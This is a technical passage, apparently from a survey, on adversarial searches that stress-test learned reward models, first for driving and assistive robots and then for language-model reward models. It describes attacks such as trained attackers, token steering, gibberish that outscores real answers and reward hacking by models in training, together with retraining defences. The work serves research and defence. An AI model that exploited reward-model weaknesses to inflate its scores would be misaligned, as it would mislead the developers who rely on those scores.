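A second program searched for three-second sequences of accelerations that break a norm. It found between 170 and 21,784 for each norm, and Sohani and colleagues labelled them as non-human driving. They trained neural networks to separate these sequences from the recordings, one network for green lights and one for red. To limit what a driver may do next, the method tries every acceleration and keeps those that the network labels human. The lowest acceleration it keeps is the hardest braking that a following car must be ready for.

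The networks classified 99.4% to 99.9% of test examples correctly, which Sohani and colleagues take as a sign that the task was too easy. The invented sequences could jump from hard braking to strong acceleration within half a second, which drivers do not do. A network can separate such sequences from real driving and still accept many strange actions that are less extreme. In the two cases the paper plots, the limit was tighter than the physical one of −10 metres per second squared, but it still allowed very hard braking. In many other cases it restricted nothing. Some labels may also be wrong, since real drivers sometimes break norms.

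A classifier trained only on crude fakes is unprepared for subtler ones. A search for failures makes this weakness worse, because it looks for dangerous actions that the classifier accepts.

### RIGID and the natural-adversarial frontier

RIGID, introduced by He, Erickson and colleagues in *Quantifying Assistive Robustness Via the Natural-Adversarial Frontier* (2023), trains the classifier on the adversary's own motions. It also looks for the worst failure at every level of naturalness instead of choosing a single limit. He and colleagues argue that almost any robot fails if the person may move very unnaturally, while a search that stays too close to the reference motions may find no interesting failures.

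The method needs a set of reference motions and a robot policy, the trained program that chooses the robot's actions. It then trains a simulated person by reinforcement learning to maximise

−R(robot, person) − λ · D(person, reference).

R is the reward that the robot earns with this person, and her objective rises as R falls. D measures how easily a classifier can tell her motions from the reference motions. Training alternates between updating the person to raise her objective and updating the classifier towards scoring her motions at 1 and the reference motions at −1. D grows with the square of her score, so the penalty disappears when the classifier cannot tell the two kinds of motion apart and scores hers at 0. The weight λ sets how much natural motion matters relative to lowering the robot's reward. At λ = 0 she tries only to lower that reward, and at a very large λ she copies the reference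 motions.

Each trained person is a point on a graph. The horizontal axis shows naturalness, the average rate at which the classifier labels the person's motions as reference motions. The vertical axis shows the robot's loss, scaled from 0 to 1. The frontier consists of the points that no other point beats on both axes, and the area under it gives a single score. A small area means that the robot fails only when people move unnaturally.

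RIGID tries values of λ from 0.00001 to 10, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, then adds more values where naturalness changed most. Computing one frontier takes 54 training runs and 648 processor-core hours, whereas a 2δ search for one plan takes a quarter of a second. The extra computation makes it possible to test the robot's whole policy instead of one plan from one starting position.

Sweeping λ can still miss failures. He and colleagues observed that naturalness tends to jump suddenly as λ rises. A dent in the frontier would explain these jumps, because a weighted sum never selects a point inside a dent, whatever the weights. In the earlier example, this is why no weights on speed and space selected the balanced action C. A failure in the dent could be natural enough to worry about, yet the search would not select it at any λ.

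#### The itch-scratching test

The test uses a simulated robot arm that scratches an itch on a seated person's arm. Only the person knows where the itch is. The robot and the person both earn reward when the robot scratches the right place, and both lose reward when it touches other parts of her body. Each episode lasts 15 seconds and has 100 time steps, and the robot succeeds if it keeps meaningful contact for 25 of them.

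He and colleagues first trained a simulated person and a robot together. They then kept that person unchanged and trained a new robot policy to help her. The new policy succeeded almost every time. They used forty recordings of the pair, ten minutes in all, as the reference motions. RIGID then found many failures with naturalness scores between 0.4 and 0.8, including motions that led the robot's arm to hit the person's head.

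He and colleagues tested whether people could find worse failures than RIGID. In virtual reality, eight novices were assisted by two robot policies as they would be in daily use. One of the researchers then acted as an expert and tried to make the robot collide with them. Every motion by the novices and the expert fell below the frontier, meaning that RIGID had found a motion at least as natural that did the robot more harm. The expert comparison is stronger evidence, since the novices were not trying to cause failures. The expert also broke the policy with the larger area more easily, by extending an arm, which sent the robot into an unstable rotation. This is only weak evidence that the area predicts failures in use, because the test involved two policies and one expert.

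Fifteen other novices evaluated the naturalness score. They watched reference motions, then compared pairs of motions with similar scores, one from RIGID and one from a virtual-reality user, and rated which was closer to the reference. They saw no large difference, as expected from the similar scores. However, they judged similarity to a simulated person and were not asked whether a real person would move like that.

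#### Four ways of training the robot

He and colleagues used the area to compare four training methods. Plain training uses one simulated person. The population method, from earlier work on adversarial training, uses three simulated people, each trained from a different random starting point. PALM, an earlier method by some of the same researchers, trains with a varied group and learns a compact description of how each person moves. The fourth continues plain training and adds failures that RIGID found.

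| Training method | Area under the frontier (lower is better) | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 0.630 | 1.0 |
| Population of three | 0.584 | 0.83 |
| PALM | 0.668 | 0.95 |
| Plain training plus RIGID's failures | 0.473 | 1.0 |

PALM has a larger area than plain training, so it is less robust by this measure, and it also succeeded less often. The paper's text nonetheless says that the existing robustness methods improve on plain training. PALM's worse results may be partly because it trained with itches anywhere on both arms, while the others had two fixed itch positions.

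Two policies from the same plain training, with different random seeds, had visibly different frontiers, and the comparison gives only one area for each method. A gap of 0.04 or 0.05 could therefore come from the seed. The drop to 0.473 is much larger, and the success rate did not fall. But the test favours that method because RIGID supplied both the extra training cases and the measurement, using the same reference person for both.

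#### What the naturalness score leaves out

The main weakness of the experiment is the simulated reference person, who learned together with the first robot and so moves in a way that suits a robot. The classifier would classify the movements of a real patient with a tremor or a stiff shoulder as unnatural. Failures with that patient would then appear at the low-naturalness end of the graph, where a designer worries least. He et al. suggest using recordings of real people, which could be used in RIGID without changing the method.

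The classifier also judges each moment separately, so it can learn that a pose is odd but miss an odd sequence of ordinary poses. RIGID, like the 2δ search, may therefore accept motions with strange timing. He and colleagues also tried a statistical measure of distance between sets of motions instead of the classifier. This measure did worse in some cases but found some failures that the classifier had missed, and they suggest combining several measures.

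The method also depends on reinforcement learning finding the harmful motions, so He and colleagues advise testers to run it first at λ = 0 and at a very large λ, to confirm that it can learn both harmful motions and motions that closely imitate people's. If it cannot learn the harmful ones, a small area may only mean that the training failed.

### Partners who still want to cooperate

A simulated person can move naturally and still be a poor test if no robot could do well with her. Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, address this problem in Overcooked, a game in which two players cook soup together. They trained a generative model on 100,000 simulated games between cooperative players, so that each input to the model produces a different style of partner. They then froze the model and let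 an adversary choose only its input. The adversary can search for the styles that are hardest to play with, but it cannot change the model to produce a partner who sabotages the game.

Even with the model frozen, an adversary that aimed only for a low joint score kept choosing poor players, including one who stood still in a corner. Chaudhary and colleagues therefore had it maximize regret, which is the score a partner reaches with a copy of herself minus her score with the agent in training. The player in the corner also scores nothing with a copy of herself, so her regret is zero and the adversary has no reason to choose her.

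In a study with 40 people, the agent that trained against this adversary scored 38% higher than the previous best method in the harder of two kitchens, but the two methods did not differ significantly in the other. Although the generative model had learned only from simulated players, the agent's results with real people suggest that the model covered a useful range of human playing styles.

Regret would also help in the lane change. For each driver the search finds, the designer could compute the best reward any plan would have earned against her and subtract what the chosen plan earned. The difference is small if she would have hit the white car whatever it did, and large if another plan would have avoided the collision. Regret does not measure how plausible her actions are, so the search would still need a separate limit on that.

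### The limits compared

Only the 2δ condition starts from a learned reward model and is used to measure how wrong that model would have to be. RIGID and the Overcooked method need no reward model of the person, and a failure they find may come from the robot's policy alone. A designer who has a learned reward can use both kinds of limit by searching with the 2δ condition and then scoring how natural each counterexample is with a classifier trained on recorded driving. The most natural counterexamples are worth examining first.

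| Limit on the person's actions | What it needs | What it admits | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2δ condition (Sadigh and colleagues) | A learned reward and a tolerance | Action sequences with more than exp(−2δ) of the peak density | The reward model, through a plan that relies on it |
| Threshold on each action (Bansal and colleagues) | Action probabilities and a threshold | Every place that likely steps can lead to | The robot's plan, which must avoid those places |
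| Limits on learning (*Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online*) | A learning rule, a starting estimate and a threshold | Every estimate that likely actions can produce | How fast the model of the person can become right or wrong |
| Range of likely torques (Pandya and colleagues) | A predictor that uses the robot's plan | Any torque between the extremes of likely movements | The robot's policy, during training |
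| Classifier built from broken norms (Sohani and colleagues) | Recorded drives and a list of norms | Accelerations that the classifier labels human | A controller that must cope with the driver ahead |
| Naturalness at every weight λ (He and colleagues) | Reference motions and many training runs | All motions, ranked by naturalness | The robot's policy |
| Frozen generative model with regret (Chaudhary and colleagues) | Many examples of cooperative play | Partners that the model can produce | The robot's policy, during training |

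## The same kind of search on reward models for language models

Chatbot developers also use learned reward models, which score written answers instead of driving. Researchers test these models similarly, by searching for answers that the models score wrongly.

To train such a model, developers show people a question or request, called a prompt, along with two answers, and record which answer each person prefers. A neural network then learns to give every answer a score R. The fit makes the recorded choices as probable as possible under the Bradley-Terry rule:

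P(person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(B) − R(A)))

This is the noisily rational rule for a choice between two options. Developers then use reinforcement learning to adjust a language model so that its answers get higher scores, with a penalty for writing too differently from before. They also use reward models to pick the best of several answers and to screen out unwanted text.

### What changes in the test

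The search varies text instead of steering and acceleration. Text is made of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a token can't be changed by a small amount, so a solver can't simply follow the reward's gradient as it does for a driver's actions. Instead, programs try many edits and keep the best ones, or train a second language model to write answers that the reward model misjudges.

For language models, the failure is a bad answer that the reward model scores above a good one. Researchers can't identify a bad answer with a formula, as they can a crash in the driving search, so they ask people or a stronger language model to compare the two answers. Some start from an answer that people have already rejected, edit it, and assume that the edits do not improve it.

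The learned reward and the true reward also swap roles. A driver acts on her true reward, so the danger is an action that the reward model underrates, whereas a language model in training acts on the learned reward, so the danger is an answer that the reward model overrates. The argument behind the 2δ condition still works with the two rewards swapped, so if the language model finds the top-scoring answer, that answer's true reward is less than 2δ below the best answer's.

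### Score gaps and ties

Under the Bradley-Terry rule, the gap between two answers' scores determines the predicted preference. With a gap of 0.4, 60% of people are predicted to prefer the higher-scored answer. That rises to 73% with a gap of 1 and 95% with a gap of 3.

Suppose δ is 0.2. If the learned gap is 0.4, the true gap lies between 0 and 0.8, so between 50% and 69% of people prefer the higher-scored answer. If the learned gap is smaller than 0.4, the lower-scored answer may be better. A test should therefore count gaps below 2δ as ties.

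As with the questions about trajectories, a contrary judgement need not mean that the scores are wrong. At a gap of 0.4 it is weak evidence of an error, but at a gap of 3, where only 5% of judges should disagree, it is fairly strong evidence. As in driving, a confirmed error at a gap of g shows that δ is greater than g/2.

Reward models do seem to go wrong where the score gap between two answers is small. *CAMEL* (2026) measures how strongly a model prefers one answer by the log-odds it assigns, which equal the score gap under the Bradley-Terry rule. Accuracy rose sharply with the log-odds, and errors clustered where they were small.

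Two other works come close to using a tolerance. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a set of test questions for reward models, includes prompts with several correct answers. To do well on these, a model must score every correct answer above every incorrect one by more than the spread among the correct ones. If the correct answers are equally good, that spread comes entirely from model error, and δ must be more than half of it. *RewardUQ* (2026) describes reward models that give each answer a score with upper and lower bounds. The smallest plausible gap between two answers is the lower bound of one minus the upper bound of the other. If every bound were δ away from its score, this would be the learned gap minus 2δ.

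Most of the searches for failures have no such tolerance and count a failure however small the score gap is. The searches do limit how far an edit may go or what kind of text they may write.

### Failures that still read like language

In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a language model to attack a reward model. The attacker got the most reward when the attacked model gave its answer a high score and a second reward model gave it a very low one. The attacked model's score also had to exceed its average for ordinary answers to the same prompt.

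This search resembles the one over drivers, which lowers the robot's reward while keeping the driver's learned reward above a floor. The driving search sets its floor from an estimate of the model's error, whereas this one sets it from ordinary answers and uses the second reward model in place of the true reward. Without the floor, the attack never succeeded in a simulated test.

Four people then compared the attacker's answers with ordinary ones, judging about 50 pairs for each method without knowing which method had produced which answer. The table gives the share of pairs in which the judges agreed that the target had given the worse answer a higher score.

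| Reward model under attack | Human judges | DeepSeek-R1 as judge | Llama 405B as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork Gemma, 27 billion parameters | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4, 340 billion | 79% | 76% | 82% |

An earlier method that swaps words for synonyms reached only 13% to 20% with human judges. One target rewarded repetition, another tolerated nonsense in the middle of a long answer, and the third rewarded text without punctuation.

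The choice of judge can change the result more than the choice of target. On the 70-billion-parameter model, human judges confirmed more than three times as many failures as Llama 405B did. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that answers that fool the reward model may also fool language models acting as judges. A model judge can also confirm too many failures. For the synonym attack on the Skywork model, DeepSeek-R1 confirmed 56% of the failures, while people confirmed 20%. *Whose Gold?* (2026) found that crowdworkers and screened experts also disagreed substantially on the same pairs of answers, although both groups ranked six language models in the same order.

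Bukharin and colleagues repaired the reward models by adding about 1,000 pairs to the training data, each marking an ordinary answer as better than an attacking one, and retraining them from scratch. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. Language models trained against the repaired reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps before their answers got worse. Accuracy on an earlier version of RewardBench rose only from 83.3% to 84.0%. The procedure took three times as much computation as ordinary training. Adding more than about 1,000 pairs made the results worse, perhaps because the attacker's answers were too similar.

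The method can miss failures that both reward models share. If neither model has learned to penalize a fault, they agree on the score, and the attacker isn't rewarded for writing answers with that fault. Disagreement between two models was also a poor guide to the quality of ordinary answers, with a correlation of −0.05, compared with −0.70 for the attacker's answers. Estimating δ from disagreement on ordinary text would therefore tell a designer little about which answers are bad.

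*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) searches without a second reward model. It uses a language model that reliably writes good answers, or one trained on reversed preferences to write bad ones. At each step, the search picks from the five most likely next tokens the one that pushes the reward model's score the wrong way, down for good answers and up for bad ones. An extra term is meant to keep the text fluent, but in the printed formula for good answers it appears to have the wrong sign and would favour unlikely words. The restriction to five tokens still keeps the text close to normal writing.

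The search thus limits how unusual each word can be, much like the threshold on each step of a pedestrian's walk. Widening the choice to ten tokens or more exposed more bad answers with high scores but made the text less readable. Pathmanathan and Huang report success rates only in charts. Their search was better than random edits and attribute-based prompting at finding good answers with low scores, and about as good as those methods at finding bad answers with high scores. Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 checked that the answers were still good or bad as intended.

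Retraining used failures built from 5% of the original pairs, which added about 10% to the data. The new reward models were more robust on average to padding, repetition and misspelling, though one got slightly worse with unusual capitals. Their accuracy on ordinary pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on another. Both drops could be due to chance, since each test used only 512 pairs. Fine-tuning the existing model on the failures alone cut its accuracy on the second dataset to 51.5%, hardly better than guessing.

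### How the strength of the search changes the result

A search over text can miss failures for the same reason that an optimiser for driving can miss a crash. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, measured how much this matters. They studied reward models together with retrievers and rerankers, which find and order documents for a search engine. The same attacks apply to all of them because they all give a text a score.

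For reward models, the search took an answer that people had rejected and edited it until it outscored the preferred one, for up to 512 steps. At each step it kept the 16 best versions and tried 16 changes to each. The test used only prompts whose answers every model in the comparison had initially ranked correctly. There were 100 of these, with three rejected answers each. The retrained model in the table learned from several kinds of attack together.

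| Kind of edit | Success before retraining | Success after retraining | Average steps before | Average steps after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scrambled characters and words | 93.3% | 62.7% | 98 | 276 |
| Token swaps guided by the model's gradients | 95.3% | 64.7% | 94 | 272 |
| Swaps for words that fit the context | 99.3% | 97.0% | 49 | 83 |

The averages count a failed attack as 512 steps. Retraining made every attack slower, but it hardly reduced the success of the swaps that look most natural. Accuracy on ordinary pairs stayed about the same, at 62.9% compared with 63.3%.

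These success rates depend on the assumption that a rejected answer stays bad after dozens of edits. That assumption is safe when the edits scramble the text, but less safe for contextual swaps, which might occasionally correct the mistake that made people reject the answer. No judge checked the edited answers.

Tamber and colleagues also inserted an unrelated sentence into preferred answers and counted any rise in score as a failure. The score rose in 2.3% of cases before retraining and 0.03% after. Models trained only against scrambling or token swaps did not get most of this protection.

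The effect of search strength is clearest in their test on document retrievers, where they ran a weaker and a stronger version of the scrambling attack. The stronger version tried up to 16 times as many candidates.

| Retriever | Success of the weaker search | Success of the stronger search |
|---|---|---|
| No special training | 72% | 99.7% |
| Strong training against scrambling | 9% | 78% |

For retrievers, the training seems to cut the attack's success by 87% with the weaker search but by only 22% with the stronger one. Tamber and colleagues did not publish the same comparison for reward models, but the mechanism is not specific to retrievers. A success rate therefore means little without the search budget. The average number of steps needed is more informative, because it still distinguishes between two models that both eventually fail. The same caution applies to the finding by Bukharin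 and colleagues that an attack stopped working after two rounds of retraining, because they used the same kind of attacker throughout.

Larger reward models are not reliably harder to attack. In one reward model family, the scrambling attack succeeded 86% of the time against the model with 1 billion parameters, 57% against the one with 3 billion and 84% against the one with 8 billion.

Retraining helped the language models later trained on these reward models. In head-to-head comparisons judged by Gemini 3 Flash, the model trained on the repaired reward model won about 46% of the time, the model trained on the original won 39% to 43%, and the rest were ties. The model trained on the repaired reward model also drifted less from its starting behaviour.

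### Nonsense with high scores

Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, removed the limit on meaning. They trained an attacker by reinforcement learning, using only the target reward model's score, and arranged for its output to reach that model as strings that are not language. No judge is necessary, because any reader can see that the text is nonsense. An attack counted as successful if the nonsense outscored GPT-5's answer to the same prompt.

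They tested two Skywork-Reward-V2 reward models, one built on Llama and one on Qwen. The Llama version had ranked first on *RewardBench 2*. Each attack produced eight texts for each of 100 prompts.

| Text | Average score, Llama version | Beat GPT-5 | Average score, Qwen version | Beat GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | 17.5 | – | 8.1 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.4 | 0% | −7.9 | 1% |
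| First attack | 33.6 | 97.6% | 16.9 | 97.9% |
| Second attack | 43.8 | 100% | 14.8 | 92.9% |

Random nonsense gets low scores, so these reward models do not give high scores to strange text in general. The second attack on the Llama version succeeded only 1% of the time before training and 100% after it, so the high scores came from the search.

On the Llama version, nonsense from the second attack scored 26 points higher on average than GPT-5's answers. If the scores keep the scale of the Bradley-Terry rule, the model predicts odds of more than 200 billion to one that a person would prefer the nonsense. A tolerance that covered every possible string would have to exceed 13 on that scale, which would turn nearly every comparison between real answers into a tie. A tolerance for text is therefore useful only over a limited set of strings, such as fluent answers, just as limits on naturalness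 keep a search over drivers to plausible movements.

The score also depended on the length of the text. Zhang and colleagues cut the texts from the first attack on the Llama version short at various points. Up to 1,792 tokens, the average score stayed below that of GPT-5's answers. At the full 2,048 tokens, it jumped from about 7 to more than 30. Testing only shorter texts would have missed this failure. They leave retraining on the nonsense to future work.

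### Newer searches

Shihab and Afrin (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, test models that score each step of a worked solution to a mathematics problem. The search starts from a correct solution and makes edits that change its final answer to a wrong one. A program can check that the answer is wrong, so no judge is needed. The search sorts the edits into five types and five sizes and keeps the worst failure in each of the 25 combinations, so that it does not return many versions of the same edit.

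One model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, had 44 failures when a solution's score was the average of its step scores, and only one when it was the lowest step score. This is because extra high-scoring steps raise an average but cannot raise a minimum. After retraining on the failures, the model had one failure under the average in a new search, down from 44, and none on a second set of problems, down from 41.

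Shihab and Afrin also define a threshold, somewhat like a tolerance, and count an edit as a failure only if it raises the score by more than this amount. They set it to zero in their experiments and advise setting it above numerical noise in practice. Setting it at the model's own error would probably have separated two very different cases. The largest gain on the Qwen model was 0.294 on a scale from 0 to 1, but on a second model it was only 0.005.

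Other recent searches look for patterns that a reader can understand. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) have a language model propose, in plain words, features that a reward model might wrongly favour, then refine the proposals over many rounds. They found that a leading open reward model often preferred answers with redundant spacing or made-up content. *RewardExplainer* (2026) drew six such patterns from 50 pairs of answers, including needless elaboration and prestigious-sounding language, and used them to build training data that made three reward models less sensitive to superficial cues.

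*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) runs the search during training. A language model reads groups of answers, each marked as higher- or lower-scored, and lists serious flaws that only the higher-scored ones share. Training then penalises those flaws. Searching during training makes sense because the model being trained keeps finding new weaknesses in the reward model, and a single search beforehand would miss some of them.

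| Search | Limit on the text | Success | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained attacker (Bukharin and colleagues) | Must outscore the average ordinary answer | 79–100% with human judges | No success after two rounds |
| Word-by-word steering (Pathmanathan and Huang) | Five most likely tokens at each step | Charts only | Smaller losses from most kinds of edit |
| Repeated edits (Tamber and colleagues) | At most 512 steps | 93–99% | 63–97% |
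| Nonsense (Zhang and colleagues) | Length only | 93–100% | Not tested |
| Edits to solutions (Shihab and Afrin) | 25 combinations of type and size | 44 failures | 1 failure |

The success rates in the table are not comparable because each search had its own targets, definition of failure and budget.

### Which failures matter where

When a language model trains against a reward model, the penalty for drifting decides which failures it can reach. Training maximises the score minus β times the drift, where β is the weight of the penalty. The model that does this best multiplies the starting probability of each answer by exp(R/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. A bad answer B therefore becomes more common than a good answer A when

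R(B) − R(A) > β · ln(p(A) / p(B)),

where p is the probability of an answer before training.

If β is 0.01, a fluent but flawed answer that was 1,000 times less likely than a good one at the start needs a score advantage of only 0.07. Now consider 2,000 tokens of nonsense, each about 22,000 times less likely than in ordinary text. The logarithm of the total likelihood ratio is about 20,000, so the nonsense needs an advantage of 200. The largest average advantage that Zhang and colleagues found was 26. With β at 0.001, however, the nonsense would need an advantage of only 20. These figures are rough because nonsense often repeats itself, which makes later tokens easier to predict.

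The language model also has to produce an answer before training can reinforce it, and a fluent model almost never writes such nonsense. Zhang and colleagues had to scramble the attacker's output and switch off the drift penalty. Pathmanathan and Huang argue that a reward model need not guard against garbled text as long as the language model does not produce it. The same holds when the reward model picks the best of several answers, because it only chooses among answers the language model has written.

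Results in practice fit this argument. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) used GPT-4o to look for signs that trained models were exploiting their reward. In the Llama models, it rarely found garbled tokens but did find stock openings and closings. Nearly all the smallest Qwen model's answers began with the same word. When Bukharin and colleagues deliberately trained a model for three times too long, its answers were often still good but had quirks such as excessive formatting.

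When the reward model is a training target, plausible failures are therefore the first to look for, and they are common. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight open reward models on pairs of answers, one good and one readable but designed to exploit a known weakness. The models scored the good answer higher 67.5% to 84.1% of the time. When the bad answers had their expressions of doubt removed, one model scored the good answer higher only 21% of the time, well below chance.

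High-scoring nonsense matters more when people outside the developer's control write the text. A reward model that ranks submissions or screens messages has to score whatever arrives, and no drift penalty restrains the author. If nobody reads the text before the score takes effect, a garbled message with a high score does as much harm as a well-written one. A human reader or a separate fluency check would stop most garbled text, but neither would stop word swaps that fit the context. Retraining by Tamber and colleagues also did least to stop these swaps.

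## What to do with a counterexample

A counterexample shows that the system depends on a difference in reward smaller than the error that the tolerance allows. In the invented lane change with four actions, the driver's learned reward was 1.00 for keeping her speed and 0.70 for speeding up, which causes a crash. With a tolerance δ of 0.16, the search returns speeding up as a counterexample. The white car's plan is safe only if the driver prefers to keep her speed, and a learned difference of 0.30 is too small to guarantee that at this tolerance.

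The fault behind the counterexample may lie in the reward, the plan or the tolerance, and each needs a different repair. The counterexample does not show that the learned reward is wrong, because the search would return it even if that reward were exactly right for every driver. To find which is at fault, the designer compares how often people take or prefer the action with how often the model predicts it.

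| What people do | Where the fault lies | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| They take or prefer the action more often than the model predicts | The learned reward underrates the action | New comparisons or new features |
| Some take it, but no more often than the model predicts | The plan leaves too little margin | Plan against every action the tolerance allows |
| Nobody takes it | The tolerance admits actions that people avoid | A tighter limit on the search |

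The noisily rational rule predicts how often drivers will take each action. If the rewards in the example are on the rule's scale, a driver with these four options speeds up 21% of the time. If she can only speed up or keep her speed, she speeds up 43% of the time. If real drivers match these figures, the learned reward is right, and the plan is bad because the planner prepared only for the most probable response. A larger reward gap would make speeding up rarer, but a car that merges thousands of times would still encounter drivers who speed up.

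### Checking one case

The check has three steps:

1. Replay the case in the simulator and let the white car replan.
2. Show the case to people alongside the action that the model predicts.
3. Compare their answers with the model's ranking.

The search by Sadigh and colleagues assumes the white car sticks to its first plan, so the crash it finds may be a false alarm. In the replay, the simulator feeds in the driver's actions one at a time, and the white car responds. If it abandons the merge in time, the designer should recompute the driver's rewards, since the white car's response changes them. Speeding up might score 0.95 instead of 0.70 once the white car moves out of her way, so she would be more likely to speed up, but doing so would no longer cause a crash.

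If the cars still collide, the designer needs to know whether any plan could have prevented it. *Using control synthesis to generate corner cases* (2018) raises this question about failures found by falsification, and proposes a way to generate starting conditions from which safety is hard but not necessarily impossible. If no manoeuvre could have saved the white car once the driver sped up, the car must decide differently before it starts to merge.

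For the second step, people watch two clips with the same starting situation, one for each action, in random order. It is better to stop the clips before the outcome and ask people what they would do. If the clips show the outcome, nearly everyone will reject the one with the crash, even though a driver may speed up expecting the other car to give way. Since people do not always act as they say, another option is to observe them in a driving simulator.

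Suppose 100 people answer. If the model is exactly right, there is a 95% chance that between 33 and 52 of them will choose speeding up. If 70 choose it, the learned reward is wrong. Under the noisily rational rule, a share of 70% means that the true reward of speeding up is higher than the alternative's by ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. The model put it 0.30 lower, so it misjudged the difference by 1.15. Covering that error would take a δ above 0.57, so the tolerance of 0.16 was also much too small.

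If only five of 100 people choose to speed up, the model overrates that action, but a plan that crashes with 5% of drivers is still a bad plan. If nobody speeds up, the true share could still be as high as 3%. The designer therefore needs another reason to dismiss the counterexample, for example that its steering changes direction faster than any recorded driver's.

### Choosing a few informative questions

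One disputed pair may point to a wider error, but a designer can't ask people about every pair. *Value Alignment Verification*, by Brown, Schneider, Dragan and Niekum, studies how to choose a short list of questions that settles whether a robot's values match a person's. They compare it to a driving test that any candidate can take. The robot answers the questions and the person marks the answers. A designer can test a learned reward model in the same way, by marking its answers against people's choices.

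They call a robot ε-aligned if, from every starting state, its behaviour earns a total within ε of the best possible under the person's reward, and exactly aligned if ε is zero.

The exact test assumes that the robot always takes the best action under its own reward, and that its reward and the person's are weighted sums of the same features. In each state, the tester pairs an action that is best for the person with one that is not, and subtracts the feature totals that follow the second action from those that follow the first. The robot passes if its weights give every difference a positive score.

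Many of these conditions are redundant, so the test can be short. In the earlier example with two features, action A scores 1 for speed and 0 for space, B scores 0 and 1, and C scores 0.4 on both. Suppose the person's weights are 0.6 for speed and 0.4 for space, so that A is best. The robot must prefer A to B, which requires w₁ > w₂, and A to C, which requires 0.6w₁ > 0.4w₂. If neither weight is negative, any robot that prefers A to B also prefers A to C, so it is enough to ask whether the robot prefers A to B. Brown and colleagues find the redundant conditions with a linear program. In a small grid world where a robot must reach a goal without entering the water, two comparisons were enough to verify any robot of this kind.

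If the tester can see only the robot's actions, they can't be certain it is aligned, because it might act differently the next time it is in the same state. Brown and colleagues tried three rules for choosing which states to ask about. The most accurate, adapted from a method for teaching with few examples, was almost always right but occasionally passed a misaligned robot.

#### The approximate test

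People can't write down their reward function, so Brown and colleagues also built a test from preferences alone. A program asks a person to compare pairs of trajectories and estimates her reward from the answers. It then deletes repeated and redundant questions. It also deletes any question where the estimated difference in reward is below ε, because an acceptable robot could get it wrong. The remaining questions form the test.

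The researchers tried this in a driving simulator. With a simulated person answering 100 questions, the best tests classified every candidate reward function correctly, and one of these tests needed only six of the questions. Collecting more than 50 answers improved accuracy very little. In a pilot study, the researchers answered the questions themselves, and accuracy peaked at 72% on a set of reward functions chosen to be about half aligned. That figure is uncertain because they decided which reward functions were aligned by looking at the driving each one produced. They call this procedure unjustified, since a reward function can look reasonable on one drive and fail in situations that the drive never reaches.

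Deleting questions with small differences works for an overall check but not for testing a counterexample. The two actions in a counterexample differ by less than 2δ in learned reward, so a test with ε set to 2δ would delete the comparison in doubt. The designer has to put that question back and ask it many times, because people's answers are noisiest when the difference is small.

Brown and colleagues also prove that two tests can be enough to check a robot's alignment in every environment with the same states and rewards, if the tester can build the test environments. Suppose rewards are scaled from 0 for the worst state to 1 for the best, and one state is worth 0.7 to the person. In the first test environment, the robot can stay in that state or accept a gamble with a 65% chance of the best state and a 35% chance of the worst. An aligned robot stays. In the second, the chance of the best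 state is 75%, and an aligned robot gambles. A robot that makes both choices has a reward between 0.65 and 0.75 for that state. However, each test requires a choice in every state, which is not feasible for driving, where the states are continuous.

#### Later work on measuring agreement

The test returns only a pass or a fail. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) replaces this with a score from −1 to 1, the trajectory alignment coefficient. A person compares pairs of trajectories, and the score is the number of pairs on which the reward function agrees with her, minus the number on which it disagrees, divided by the total, with an adjustment for ties. In a study with 11 practitioners, they picked reward functions that led to good behaviour 41% more often when they had access to the score.

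A harmless disagreement and a dangerous one can produce the same score. Four actions form six pairs, so if people and the model disagree on only one pair, the score is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. The error harms nobody if people rank braking above keeping speed and the model reverses them. But if people rank speeding up above drifting and the model reverses them, it underrates the action that causes the crash. A designer should therefore look at the disputed pair first and use the score to judge the model as a whole.

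In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), Muslimani, Du and colleagues asked practitioners to tune eight reward weights for a simulated spacecraft landing. Reward functions from the six people who saw the score produced successful landings 63% of the time on average, compared with 20% for the five who did not. The groups were small, and one of the researchers supplied all the preferences. People who saw the score still adjusted the weights 44 times on average, so the researchers also turned the score into a training objective. In the racing simulator Gran Turismo 7, reward models trained this way captured different driving styles better than models trained with the usual objective.

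Other work does not assume a single true reward. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) studies whether one model will satisfy new requirements drawn from the same population as those it has already met. This approach may suit driving, where people disagree about how much room to leave.

Brown and colleagues get an efficient exact test by assuming a rational robot and shared linear features. These assumptions look important given how hard verification can be. According to *The Alignment Trap* (2025), checking that a policy is perfectly safe is coNP-complete, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) reports a similar result for neural networks.

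### Finding the scenes where a reward fails

Even good questions about one scene can miss an error that appears only in another. He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, wrote a program that proposes scenes in which a reward function is likely to go wrong. The reward function is for the autonomous car itself, and an engineer sets its weights by hand. Usually the engineer picks weights that work in a few scenes, then revises them after discovering bad behaviour in another scene, perhaps on the road.

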